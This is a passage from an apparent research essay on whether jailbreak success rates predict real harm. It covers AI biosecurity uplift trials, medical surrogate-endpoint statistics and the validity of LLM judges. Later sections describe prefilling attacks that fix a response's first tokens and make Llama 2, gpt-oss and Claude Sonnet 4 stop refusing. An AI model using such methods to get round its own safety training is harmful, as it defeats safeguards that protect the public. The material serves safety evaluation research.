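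None of these trials compares one jailbreak with another. Hong and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers, and Anthropic used versions of its models with the safeguards removed, so the trials estimate what a model adds without safeguards. A real jailbreak may add less because it can make the answers worse, although Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that this loss of quality shrinks as models improve.

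Participants in the Active Site trial worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Four people with models and five without completed all three tasks, so the measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points.

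With so few successes, this number is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut completion by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks proved much harder. Growing cells was the exception, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, an uplift of 13.5 points that just missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A pooled analysis, which the researchers added after seeing the low completion rates, put the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

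Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. With models, novices' share of right answers rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, an uplift of roughly 12 percentage points. That is 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues say that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats this, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of the shares of right answers.

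The models gave novices no advantage on one of the eight task sets, which consisted of long virology problems. Novices scored 0.534 with models and 0.582 without, a difference too small to mean much. Participants had received the published paper that described the method, so the internet-only group already had the most important source. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why the models didn't help.

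Anthropic's virology trial raises the separate problem of what counts as completing the task. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. People with Mythos Preview did significantly better than those with only the internet, but even the best protocol had two such failures. Nobody wrote a working protocol, so the uplift is zero if that is the task, but it is clear if the task is to get closer to one. A protocol with two critical failures is useless to a novice but might be quite valuable to someone who can spot and fix them.

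Anthropic also gave Mythos 5, released in June 2026, to five teams of three people (a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models) and asked them for a catastrophic biological scenario. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. The strongest result came from a harmless exercise on protecting rice from a plant disease. Two of three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant disease specialists, and graders estimated that the teams did in 16 hours what would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Neither exercise had a group working without the model, so the uplift in both is based on people's estimates. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later version, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about that model's risk but objects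 that the conclusion may depend on fewer than ten experts, with no independent check disclosed.

### When written tests and laboratory work disagree

Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, but one group found little or no uplift and the other found a lot. Chance probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because a 3.4-fold increase lies well outside the interval from the laboratory trial. The participants and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of laboratory work. Still, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* presents the two results as a sign that models help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work.

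Hong and colleagues offer some reasons. Experts write most biology tests in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice that an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first orders sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right things. Some skills are also hard to learn from text, such as keeping cells free of contamination or telling by eye whether they are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

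Even on purely written tasks, a model's test scores can overstate how much it helps people. In automated tests, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 out of 1 on two long virology tasks, and 0.574 on a virology quiz on which experts average 0.221. Yet none of the 12 biologists who used it wrote a complete protocol. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. Users don't get the full benefit of the model's ability, and grading only the model's answers cannot measure how much they miss.

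A judge that reads responses can therefore establish at most that their content is specific and correct. How much uplift that content gives depends on what is stopping the attacker. For a task that ends in text or code, such as writing a fraudulent email, a good answer may be nearly all the attacker needs, but even a perfect answer may change little if the obstacle is handling cells or obtaining materials. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* makes a similar point about tests for bioweapons risk, which arguably miss physical bottlenecks. It describes the importance of these bottlenecks as uncertain and calls for physical trials to measure it.

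The laboratory trial may also understate what models can do. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access to them never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, and models have improved considerably since the summer of 2025. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Until results from such trials are available, the best laboratory evidence on uplift concerns models that are well over a year old.

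### Harm without new information

The attacker in the cases so far has lacked some piece of knowledge, but many harms don't require any special knowledge. Almost anyone can write an abusive message or a letter in which an invented relative begs for money, and a model mostly makes it easier to write them in large numbers.

Uplift can still describe this if one defines the task carefully. Suppose a fraudster writes 20 letters a day by hand, each with a 1% chance of fooling its reader. With a model he sends 2,000 a day, but they are clumsier, and each has only a 0.5% chance. If the task is to fool the reader of one letter, which is what a judge measures by grading letters one at a time, the uplift is negative. If the task is to fool at least one person that day, the chance rises from about 18% to almost 100%, and the expected number of victims rises from one every five days to ten a day.

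Scores built around instructions can miss harms such as misinformation. Chan and colleagues combined actionability and informativeness into a score and compared it with people's verdicts on 360 responses. The correlation was 0.88 for requests about chemicals but only 0.42 for misinformation. In misinformation cases, people often request an article to spread rather than steps to follow, and a false article can do damage without being actionable.

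With agents, the harm comes from what the model does. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes a test from the Mythos Preview system card in which a model without safeguards tries to run an influence campaign on simulated social media platforms. One scenario is a campaign to discourage people from voting. The platforms have moderators and other obstacles, so the test measures whether the model can carry out a campaign, which is much closer to harm than whether it agrees to write the posts. But the test doesn't measure actual harm, because the platforms are simulated and no real voter sees them.

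### What disclosed misuse cases can show

Language models have already been involved in some real harm. Brown and colleagues describe a January 2025 attack in which someone set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. One person died and seven were injured. The attacker had used ChatGPT while planning it, and his questions included how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown and colleagues also cite an OpenAI report on people who used language models at every step of fraudulent job applications, from cover letters to interview questions.

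In both cases, many of the requests look ordinary on their own. A model would have little reason to refuse them, so the attacker may not have needed a jailbreak. We can learn very little about this kind of misuse from an ASR measured on openly harmful requests. The cases also don't establish uplift. A search engine can tell people whether fireworks are legal in Arizona, and nobody knows whether the attack would have gone ahead without ChatGPT.

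Known cases of misuse also can't give a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many people tried to misuse a model, including those who failed or gave up. Two known cases could come from 20 attempts or from two million. The count of harms is incomplete too, because a case becomes known only if someone detects it, connects it to a model and makes it public. A company that searches harder for misuse will find more of it, and could seem more dangerous than one that doesn't search at all. The cases prove that people who do harm use these models, but they can't show whether a jailbreak with twice the attack success rate leads to twice the harm, or to any more harm at all.

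### From attack success rates to harm

No study appears to have tested whether ASR predicts human uplift or realised harm, though limited literature searches can't rule one out. The closest work measures only model outputs. Brown and colleagues measure how much an attack improves answers over those of a weak model. Mahato's *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) uses "uplift" for changes in benchmark scores and makes no claim about what people can do. Mahato points out that neither a refusal rate nor a label such as "redacted" shows what information remains in the answers users receive. None of the study's automated graders passed Mahato's tests for judging this, so the study lacked a reliable measure even of what the answers contained.

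*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to fully linking jailbreak measurements to real harm. In its hypothetical example, a developer hires people to get past a model's safeguards and records how long they take to get each harmful request answered. The developer then estimates how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of work, and how much time novices are willing to spend. The developer combines these to estimate the risk with the protected model, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

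Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice gives up after ten weeks. Their chance of success is 1% without the model and 5% with an unprotected model, an uplift of 4 percentage points. If getting past the safeguards takes six of those weeks, and the remaining four give a 2% chance, the uplift falls to 1 point. An ASR would count this jailbreak as a success, just as it would one that took six minutes. The method of Clymer and colleagues is better in this respect, but the developer is hypothetical, many of the inputs are expert estimates, and nobody has checked its predictions against measured uplift.

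Testing directly whether ASR predicts uplift would be expensive. Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting the large difference they expected, but this proved too few. Even with groups of that size, comparing ten jailbreaks with an internet-only group would require 825 people for eight weeks. Telling the jailbreaks apart would probably require many more, since they are likely to differ less from each other than from the internet alone. Shorter tasks on a computer would be cheaper and could at least show whether ASR predicts uplift for text-only work.

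## How medicine tests a surrogate endpoint

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing the beats would save lives. It measured both the surrogate (extra heartbeats) and deaths, a direct test that attack success rates have not yet had.

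The participants had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). They had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Each of them first tried a drug openly, and only those who responded continued, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry published by Veeva. Researchers therefore knew that the drug improved the surrogate in these patients before they randomly assigned each one to the drug or a placebo.

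NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The researchers stopped both drugs in April 1989 but went on testing a third, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they changed the entry rules to find patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias. In August 1991 they stopped that part early, again because of excess deaths.

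Extra heartbeats predict death, but CAST showed that suppressing them with these drugs doesn't prevent it. Agencies that decide which treatments a health system pays for now distinguish evidence that a surrogate predicts an outcome from evidence that treatment effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a widely used framework that ranks biological plausibility lowest, an association between surrogate and outcome in individual patients higher, and an association between treatment effects on the two across randomised trials highest. Before CAST, the first two kinds of evidence supported using extra heartbeats as a surrogate, but the trial evidence was missing.

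### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate in 1989. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision-making*, explain, Prentice wanted a surrogate for which a test of "no treatment effect on $S$" would also be a valid test of "no treatment effect on $T$". Let $Z$ be 1 for a patient who gets the treatment and 0 for one who doesn't. Prentice's definition leads to four criteria:

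1. The treatment affects $T$.
2. The treatment affects $S$.
3. $S$ predicts $T$.
4. For patients with the same $S$, the treatment makes no further difference to $T$, so that $P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$.

The last criterion, full mediation, is the hardest to meet. If blood pressure fully mediates a drug's effect on strokes, a patient whose pressure is 130 with the drug has the same risk as one whose pressure is 130 without it. In CAST, the drugs reduced extra heartbeats, and patients with more extra heartbeats had a higher risk of death. Under full mediation, the drugs would therefore have reduced deaths. Deaths rose, so the criterion must have failed.

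To check full mediation when $T$ is a yes-or-no outcome such as infection, researchers can fit a regression to data from a single trial:

$$\log\frac{P(T=1)}{P(T=0)} = \mu + \beta_S Z + \gamma S.$$

Here $\beta_S$ is the treatment effect that remains after adjusting for $S$. In the version of the test in *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* (Callegaro and Tibaldi, 2019), the surrogate passes if $\gamma$ differs significantly from zero and $\beta_S$ does not. This test is too easy to pass in one respect, because a small trial may lack the data to detect a remaining effect.

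The test can also reject a perfect surrogate. Callegaro and Tibaldi simulated vaccine trials with 5,000 people each, in which the immune response accounted for all the protection. When the vaccine prevented 40% of infections, the surrogate passed in 95% of the simulated trials, about as often as it should. When the vaccine prevented about 95%, it passed in only 66%. The regression assumes a straight-line relationship between $S$ and the log-odds of infection, but the line fit poorly in these trials, and the resulting error appeared as an effect of the vaccine. Adding a squared term raised the pass rate to 96%.

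### The proportion of the effect explained

Few surrogates capture the whole of a treatment's effect, so in 1992 Freedman and colleagues proposed measuring how much they do capture. Let $\beta$ be the treatment's total effect on $T$, and $\beta_S$ the effect that remains after adjusting for $S$. The proportion explained is

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}.$$

If a drug prevents 10 strokes per 1,000 patients, and 2 of those remain after adjusting for blood pressure, then $PE$ is 80%. For outcomes that follow a normal distribution, Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, give the remaining effect as

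$$\beta_S = \beta - \alpha\,\frac{\omega_{ST}}{\omega_{SS}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the treatment's effect on $S$, $\omega_{ST}$ is the covariance of $S$ and $T$ among patients on the same treatment, and $\omega_{SS}$ is the variance of $S$. The adjustment therefore takes away the effect on $S$ multiplied by the slope that relates $S$ to $T$.

$PE$ can be below 0% or above 100%, so it isn't a true proportion despite its name. Suppose a drug prevents 5 deaths per 100 patients through the surrogate but causes 2 in another way. Its total effect is 3 fewer deaths, and $PE$ is 167%. If the drug instead prevents 2 deaths through the surrogate and causes 5 in another way, the total is 3 more deaths, and $PE$ is −67%. The estimate is also unstable when the total effect is small, because the denominator is then close to zero and the trial has measured it imprecisely.

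### From one trial to many

A single trial yields only one effect on $S$ and one effect on $T$. No amount of data from that trial can show whether a bigger effect on $S$ usually goes with a bigger effect on $T$. Around 2000, Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues therefore developed methods that use many trials. For patient $j$ in trial $i$, a simple version of their model is

$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij}, \qquad T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij}.$$

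The effects of the treatment in trial $i$ are $\alpha_i$ on the surrogate and $\beta_i$ on the true endpoint. The $\varepsilon$ terms are what remains of each patient's results after allowing for the trial and the treatment. The model yields two measures of surrogacy, each between 0 and 1:

$$R^2_{\text{indiv}} = \operatorname{corr}(\varepsilon_S, \varepsilon_T)^2, \qquad R^2_{\text{trial}} = \operatorname{corr}(\alpha_i, \beta_i)^2.$$

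A high $R^2_{\text{indiv}}$ means that a patient's surrogate value predicts that patient's outcome. A high $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ means that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome, which is what someone choosing between treatments needs to know.

Fitting everything at once is often computationally difficult, so many researchers work in two stages. They first estimate the two effects separately in each trial, then fit a line through the pairs of effects, giving more weight to trials that measured $\beta_i$ precisely. This requires many trials that recorded both endpoints, and it becomes unreliable when the true endpoint is rare. Callegaro and Tibaldi show this with a simulated dataset of 50 small groups, for which $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ was 0.77. When they turned the outcome into a yes-or-no event that almost nobody in the treated groups had, the estimate fell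 to 0.17. The surrogate was unchanged, but many treated groups now had no events, and the standard method estimates an infinite effect for such a group. A method that rules out infinite estimates gave a much higher figure.

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care sets cut-offs for how high the correlation must be, as *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* reports. It considers a surrogate highly reliable if the whole 95% confidence interval lies at or above 0.85, equivalent to an $R^2$ of about 0.72, and invalid if the whole interval lies at or below 0.70. It treats all other cases as uncertain, which makes it hard for a surrogate to qualify with data from only a few trials.

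Bujkiewicz and colleagues check predictions more directly. They hide one trial's effect on the true endpoint, predict it from that trial's effect on the surrogate and the results of the other trials, and see whether the observed effect falls within the predicted range. They repeat this for every trial.

### A surrogate that works for patients but not for treatments

A small example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose researchers test four drugs in four trials, each with three patients on the drug and three on placebo. Higher scores are better for both $S$ and $T$. In every trial, the placebo patients score 4, 5 and 6 on $S$, and each has the same score on $T$.

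| Drug | $S$ on the drug | $T$ on the drug | Effect on $S$ | Effect on $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 5 | +1 | −1 |
| C | 6, 7, 8 | 5, 6, 7 | +2 | +1 |
| D | 6, 7, 8 | 3, 4, 5 | +2 | −1 |

Among patients on the same drug, or on placebo, anyone who scores one point higher on $S$ also scores one point higher on $T$, so $R^2_{\text{indiv}}$ is 1, the highest possible value. But one of the two drugs that raise $S$ by 1 helps patients and the other harms them, and the same is true of the two drugs that raise $S$ by 2. $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ is 0. If a fifth drug raised $S$ by 2, a doctor could predict whether it helps no better than chance.

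Drugs B, C and D all affect $T$ in ways that bypass $S$, so they fail Prentice's test of full mediation. But even when every trial passes this test, the effect on $S$ can fail to predict the effect on $T$. In Schultzberg's proof, each treatment raises $S$ by 1 or 2 and affects $T$ only through $S$, but the slope linking $S$ to $T$ varies between trials. The slope is 1 or −1 where the effect on $S$ is 1, and ½ or −½ where the effect is 2. The effect on $T$ is therefore 1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the effect on $S$. A slope that changes sign would be odd for blood pressure, but not for something like the length of a chatbot's answers, since longer answers might please users of one product and annoy users of another.

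Conversely, a surrogate can predict a treatment's effect without predicting individual patients' outcomes. Suppose each treatment adds the same amount to $S$ as to $T$, while the differences between patients on the two measures are unrelated. The effect on $S$ then equals the effect on $T$, even though a patient's $S$ doesn't help predict that patient's $T$ among patients given the same treatment.

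### The smallest effect worth trusting

Even with a good $R^2_{\text{trial}}$, a small improvement in the surrogate may not be enough to predict any benefit. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on $S$ from which one can predict a benefit on $T$ with a chosen level of confidence. Suppose the line through past trials predicts an effect on $T$ of $\lambda_0 + \lambda\alpha$ for a treatment whose effect on $S$ is $\alpha$. Let $\sqrt{v}$ be the standard deviation of the prediction error, which for simplicity is the same everywhere. If positive effects are good and $\lambda$ is positive, the threshold is

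$$\alpha^* = \frac{z\sqrt{v} - \lambda_0}{\lambda},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% prediction interval. With $\lambda_0 = 0$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\sqrt{v} = 1$, a treatment has to improve $S$ by about 3.9. If predictions were twice as precise, 2.0 would be enough.

The 7.1 mmHg that Lassere and colleagues found for blood pressure and stroke is a threshold of this kind. A doctor can compare it directly with a new drug's result, which isn't possible with $R^2$. But it depends as heavily as $R^2$ does on the new drug resembling those in the past trials, and for a weak surrogate the threshold may be larger than any effect a treatment could achieve.

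### Comparing the same people with and without treatment

Prentice's test compares patients who end up with the same $S$, which can be unfair even in a randomised trial. Among patients with few extra heartbeats, those on placebo may have healthier hearts, because some of those on the drug would have many extra beats without it. A difference in deaths between the two groups could therefore come from the drug or from how healthy their hearts already were.

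In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed principal stratification to avoid this problem. Each patient has two potential values of the surrogate, $S(0)$ without the treatment and $S(1)$ with it, and likewise $T(0)$ and $T(1)$. The method groups patients by the pair $(S(0), S(1))$, which doesn't depend on the treatment they actually get. $S$ is a principal surrogate if, for every value $s$,

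$$P\big(T(1) \mid S(0)=S(1)=s\big) = P\big(T(0) \mid S(0)=S(1)=s\big).$$

In words, the treatment has no effect on the outcome $T$ among people whose surrogate $S$ it doesn't change. Frangakis and Rubin also wanted $S$ to predict $T$ well in future studies that measure only $S$.

Each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, so researchers normally observe only one value of each pair and must estimate the other. In vaccine studies, for example, they estimate the immune response that unvaccinated participants would have had to the vaccine. CAST came unusually close to observing both values of $S$, because its researchers counted beats before treatment and then tried the drug on everyone. But it left out the patients whose beats the drug did not suppress, and for $S$ to be a principal surrogate, the treatment must have no effect on deaths in those patients. A language model, unlike a patient,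 can answer the same request both with and without an attack, although its answers vary by chance.

### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) point out in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that this can happen even when the surrogate and the outcome are highly correlated.

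The treatment may cause harm through a mechanism that does not involve the surrogate. This seems the most likely explanation for CAST, because the drugs suppressed harmless-looking extra beats while more patients died of arrhythmias. The trial did not establish the mechanism.

A common cause of the surrogate and the outcome can produce the paradox even if the treatment acts only through the surrogate. Suppose fever helps people fight an infection, but the sickest patients have the highest fevers. Doctors will see that patients with high fevers die more often. A drug that only lowers fever would then improve the surrogate but cause more deaths, because it removes a benefit that the severity of the infection had hidden.

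A treatment can also improve the surrogate in patients whose survival doesn't depend on it. Suppose 80 of 100 patients have a disease in which the surrogate makes no difference to survival. The treatment improves the surrogate in those 80 and worsens it by the same amount in the other 20. The average surrogate improves, but some of the 20 die sooner and no one lives longer.

Knowing the biology better helps with all of these, but it can't rule out unknown effects of a new drug, so an old surrogate can fail with a new drug. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* recounts that rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, effectively lowered blood glucose in a well-conducted trial. The European Union later withdrew it.

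### How accepted surrogates have held up

Surrogates are common in medicine. Manyara and colleagues cite estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use one as the primary outcome, depending on the field and the definition. Since 2018, the FDA has published a table of the surrogates it accepts. The table covers more than 100 combinations of disease or use and patient population, according to *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022).

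Much of the evidence that these surrogates work is missing. Joshua Wallach of Emory University led a search for pooled analyses of trials that would support 37 surrogates in the table, for 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. *Associations between surrogate markers and clinical outcomes for non-oncologic chronic disease treatments* (2024) reports none for 22 of the surrogates and at least one for each of the other 15. Few of these analyses found strong evidence that effects on the surrogate predict effects on patients. The 22 surrogates without an analysis may still be good, but nobody has published the trial-level evidence for them that payers rank highest.

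Cancer drugs provide a more direct test, because the FDA often approves them early based on a surrogate and then requires another trial to confirm the benefit. *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), covers 46 such approvals from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 43% had shown a clinical benefit, but the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, so at least nine became regular without a demonstrated benefit. Another 22% had left the market, and 15% still had trials under way after a median of 6.3 years, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024).

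The results look worse if only longer survival counts as a benefit. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit* cites a review in which 14% of cancer drugs approved on surrogates later showed a gain in overall survival. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* counts about 194 uses of surrogates in cancer approvals between 1992 and 2019. In about a third of these, the FDA accepted the surrogate for the first time in that type of cancer, often when its link to survival was weak or absent. Payers don't always demand better evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* reviewed cancer appraisals by NICE, which advises the health service in England on what to fund, and found 37 proposed surrogates. The appraisals reported a measure of association for only six.

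These figures probably make surrogates look somewhat worse than they are. Early approvals rely on surrogates that are only reasonably likely to predict benefit, so these surrogates don't represent the best ones. A trial may also be too small to detect a real gain in survival. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer screening trials with a valid surrogate. The trials detected an effect on the surrogate 76% of the time but on deaths only 37% of the time. So a trial that finds a significant improvement in the surrogate but not in deaths doesn't prove that the surrogate is invalid. CAST is different because deaths clearly rose.

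### Four kinds of validity for language-model tests

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, applies these methods to changes in language-model products. A company that edits a prompt or changes the model can score the old and new versions with an automated judge. If the score improves, the company would like to skip the experiment on users. Schultzberg distinguishes four things people may mean when they call a test valid.

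| Level | What the test must get right | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Single responses | A judge's labels agree with human labels |
| Cross-system | The ranking of different models | Benchmark scores agree with people's preferences |
| Unit | The outcome for a single user, in Prentice's sense | Both measures on the same user |
| Trial | The effect of a change | Past changes with both effects measured |

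Companies usually check the output and cross-system levels, but the decision to release a change depends on the trial level.

To estimate $R^2_{\text{trial}}$, a company needs a log of past changes, and both effects in the log contain random error. This error makes the relationship look weaker than it is. If $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ is the true value, the value calculated directly from the log approaches

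$$\kappa_S\,\kappa_T\,R^2_{\text{trial}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\text{variance of true effects}}{\text{variance of true effects} + \text{variance of errors}}.$$

With $\kappa_S = 0.8$, $\kappa_T = 0.5$ and a true correlation of 0.6, the correlation measured from the log would be only 0.24. Schultzberg's correction subtracts the known error variances before calculating the correlation. In simulations with 200 changes, a true correlation of 0.5 and as much error as signal, the uncorrected estimate averaged about 0.13 and the corrected one about 0.53. The correction can go badly wrong if the log includes only changes that had already scored well on the surrogate. In one example, it turns a true correlation of 0.6 into 1.

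Combining different kinds of change can make a score look like a good surrogate when it isn't. Suppose a company's prompt edits lower both the score and user satisfaction by about 3 points, and its model swaps raise both by about 3. Within each group, the two effects vary by about a point and are unrelated. $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ is then 0 for each group but 0.81 for the combined log, and the score wouldn't help someone choose between two prompt edits. Medicine has the same problem, and *Uncertain magnitude of benefit* argues for validating surrogates separately for each class of drug.

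Schultzberg tested the whole procedure on 183 headline changes from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the true endpoint was the share of readers who clicked. The corrected $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ was 0.023. The rating would have had to rise by 134 points to give a 90% chance that a change would increase clicks. This was impossible on a 100-point scale, so the procedure required a real experiment for every change.

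This result is useful mainly for showing that precise measurement can't fix a surrogate that measures the wrong thing. It is weak evidence against automated judges in general, because the judge rated clarity, while people may well click on a headline because it leaves something out. The headlines also fell into ten classes with only 9 to 27 changes each, too few to rule out a relationship within any one class.

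A surrogate may also stop working once people rely on it. If a company releases every high-scoring change without running an experiment, it no longer learns what those changes do to users. Schultzberg simulated a company whose developers begin to produce changes that raise the score but don't help. The share of released changes with no benefit or a harmful effect rose to 31%, above the promised maximum of 10%. The company caught the problem in only 1.7% of simulations by checking the experiments it was still running, but in 96% when it also ran experiments on a random 40% of the high-scoring changes.

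### A weaker condition that researchers can check

Prentice's full mediation is hard to establish for an automated judge, because a new prompt or model may change the style of the answers in ways that affect the judge but not the user. Landesberg and Narayan replace it with something easier to test. They first take a small set of responses with both the judge's score $S$ and the true outcome $T$, and fit a function $f$ that predicts $T$ from $S$ and other features $X$, such as length. For each new configuration $\pi$ of the system, they then require only that the predictions are right on average:

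$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[T - f(S, X)\big] = 0.$$

Full mediation requires the whole distribution of $T$, given $S$ and $X$, to be the same in every configuration. The weaker condition allows errors that cancel out. If $f$ overrates half of the responses by 0.2 and underrates the other half by 0.2, the average is still correct, but predictions for single responses are unreliable. The advantage of the weaker condition is that researchers can check it for each new configuration by measuring the true outcome for 50 to 200 responses and testing whether the average error differs from zero.

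Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts and five configurations, with a small model as the judge and scores from GPT-5 as the true outcome. They fitted $f$ on a standard version of Llama 3.3. The predictions passed the check for a second run of the same version, for a larger Llama model and for a version with a different prompt. The predictions failed the check for a version set up to give unhelpful and confusing answers, which $f$ overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the check fails, Landesberg and Narayan recommend fitting $f$ again or reporting no score.

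The raw judge scores put pairs of configurations in the right order 91% of the time, and the best version of the method raised this to 94%. The method improved the score estimates much more. The usual 95% confidence intervals around the raw averages never contained the true value, whereas intervals that allowed for errors in $f$ did so about 95% of the time. A judge can therefore rank systems fairly well even when its raw scores are unreliable estimates of how good each system is.

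The true outcome in this experiment was a score from a language model, so the check detected that a cheap judge's scores differed from those of a more expensive one. Using the check to protect people would require measuring outcomes in people at least 50 times for each new configuration. For jailbreaks, that could mean at least 50 measurements of uplift for every new attack.

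## Why string matches and harmful answers come apart

Few research groups would have the resources to measure uplift for every new attack. Reading what a model writes after a match takes far fewer resources, and it is enough to test the first steps from a match to harm, which are whether the model has really stopped refusing and, if it has, whether it writes anything an attacker could use.

### Why an opening can predict the rest

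The words "Sure, here is how to" contain nothing harmful, yet in many models they are a good sign that a harmful answer will follow. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced this to the way models of that time learned to refuse. Llama 2 opened 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also tested versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma without refusal training, making each response begin with one of several refusal phrases. GPT-4 judged 68.6% of this Llama's ordinary responses harmful, but only 2.1% to 16.4% of those that began with a refusal phrase, depending on the phrase. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%.

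Text that begins with a refusal usually goes on refusing, and a model learns this from ordinary writing before anyone trains it to be safe. Refusal training can therefore take a shortcut and change little more than the opening. Let $x$ be the request and $h_1, h_2, \dots$ the tokens of a harmful answer $h$. Then

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_2, h_3, \dots \mid x, h_1).$$

Training can bring this product to zero by making the first factor zero, even if the second stays at 1. Such a model never starts the harmful answer by itself but would finish it if something else started it. Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of trained and untrained models along harmful answers and found much larger differences at the first few tokens than at later ones.

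The usual training methods do little to teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example answers don't begin with instructions for a bomb and then refuse. When developers instead reward or penalise the model's own responses, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful start that would be penalised.

### What follows a fixed opening

A friendly opening could accompany a harmful answer without causing it. For example, an attack that makes a request look innocent may lead the model both to open politely and to answer in full. Researchers can test whether the opening contributes to harm by fixing it themselves and judging what the model writes next. This changes the surrogate directly, which doctors can rarely do, because a drug that lowers blood pressure usually has other effects too.

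Qi and colleagues began each response with the first tokens of a prewritten harmful answer. They tested Llama 2 as released and after extra training that taught it to recover from such a start.

| Share of responses judged harmful | 5 tokens fixed | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 as released | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| Llama 2 after recovery training | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

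When Llama 2 wrote its own opening, GPT-4 judged none of its responses harmful, so the fixed opening clearly causes harm in this model, though it doesn't guarantee it. A test for the fixed opening would give a success rate of 100%, because the researchers put it there, yet 58% of the responses were harmless after a five-token opening and 43% after a 40-token one. The longer openings also contain part of the harmful answer, so they test more than a phrase of agreement.

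Later models have the same weakness. When Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) fixed the first 25 tokens of the response in *Any-Depth Alignment*, refusal rates on AdvBench requests fell from about 100% to below 10%, even for recent models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. These figures measure refusal rather than harm. The researchers searched only the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so they would have counted a later or unusually worded refusal as compliance.

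### Models that agree and then refuse

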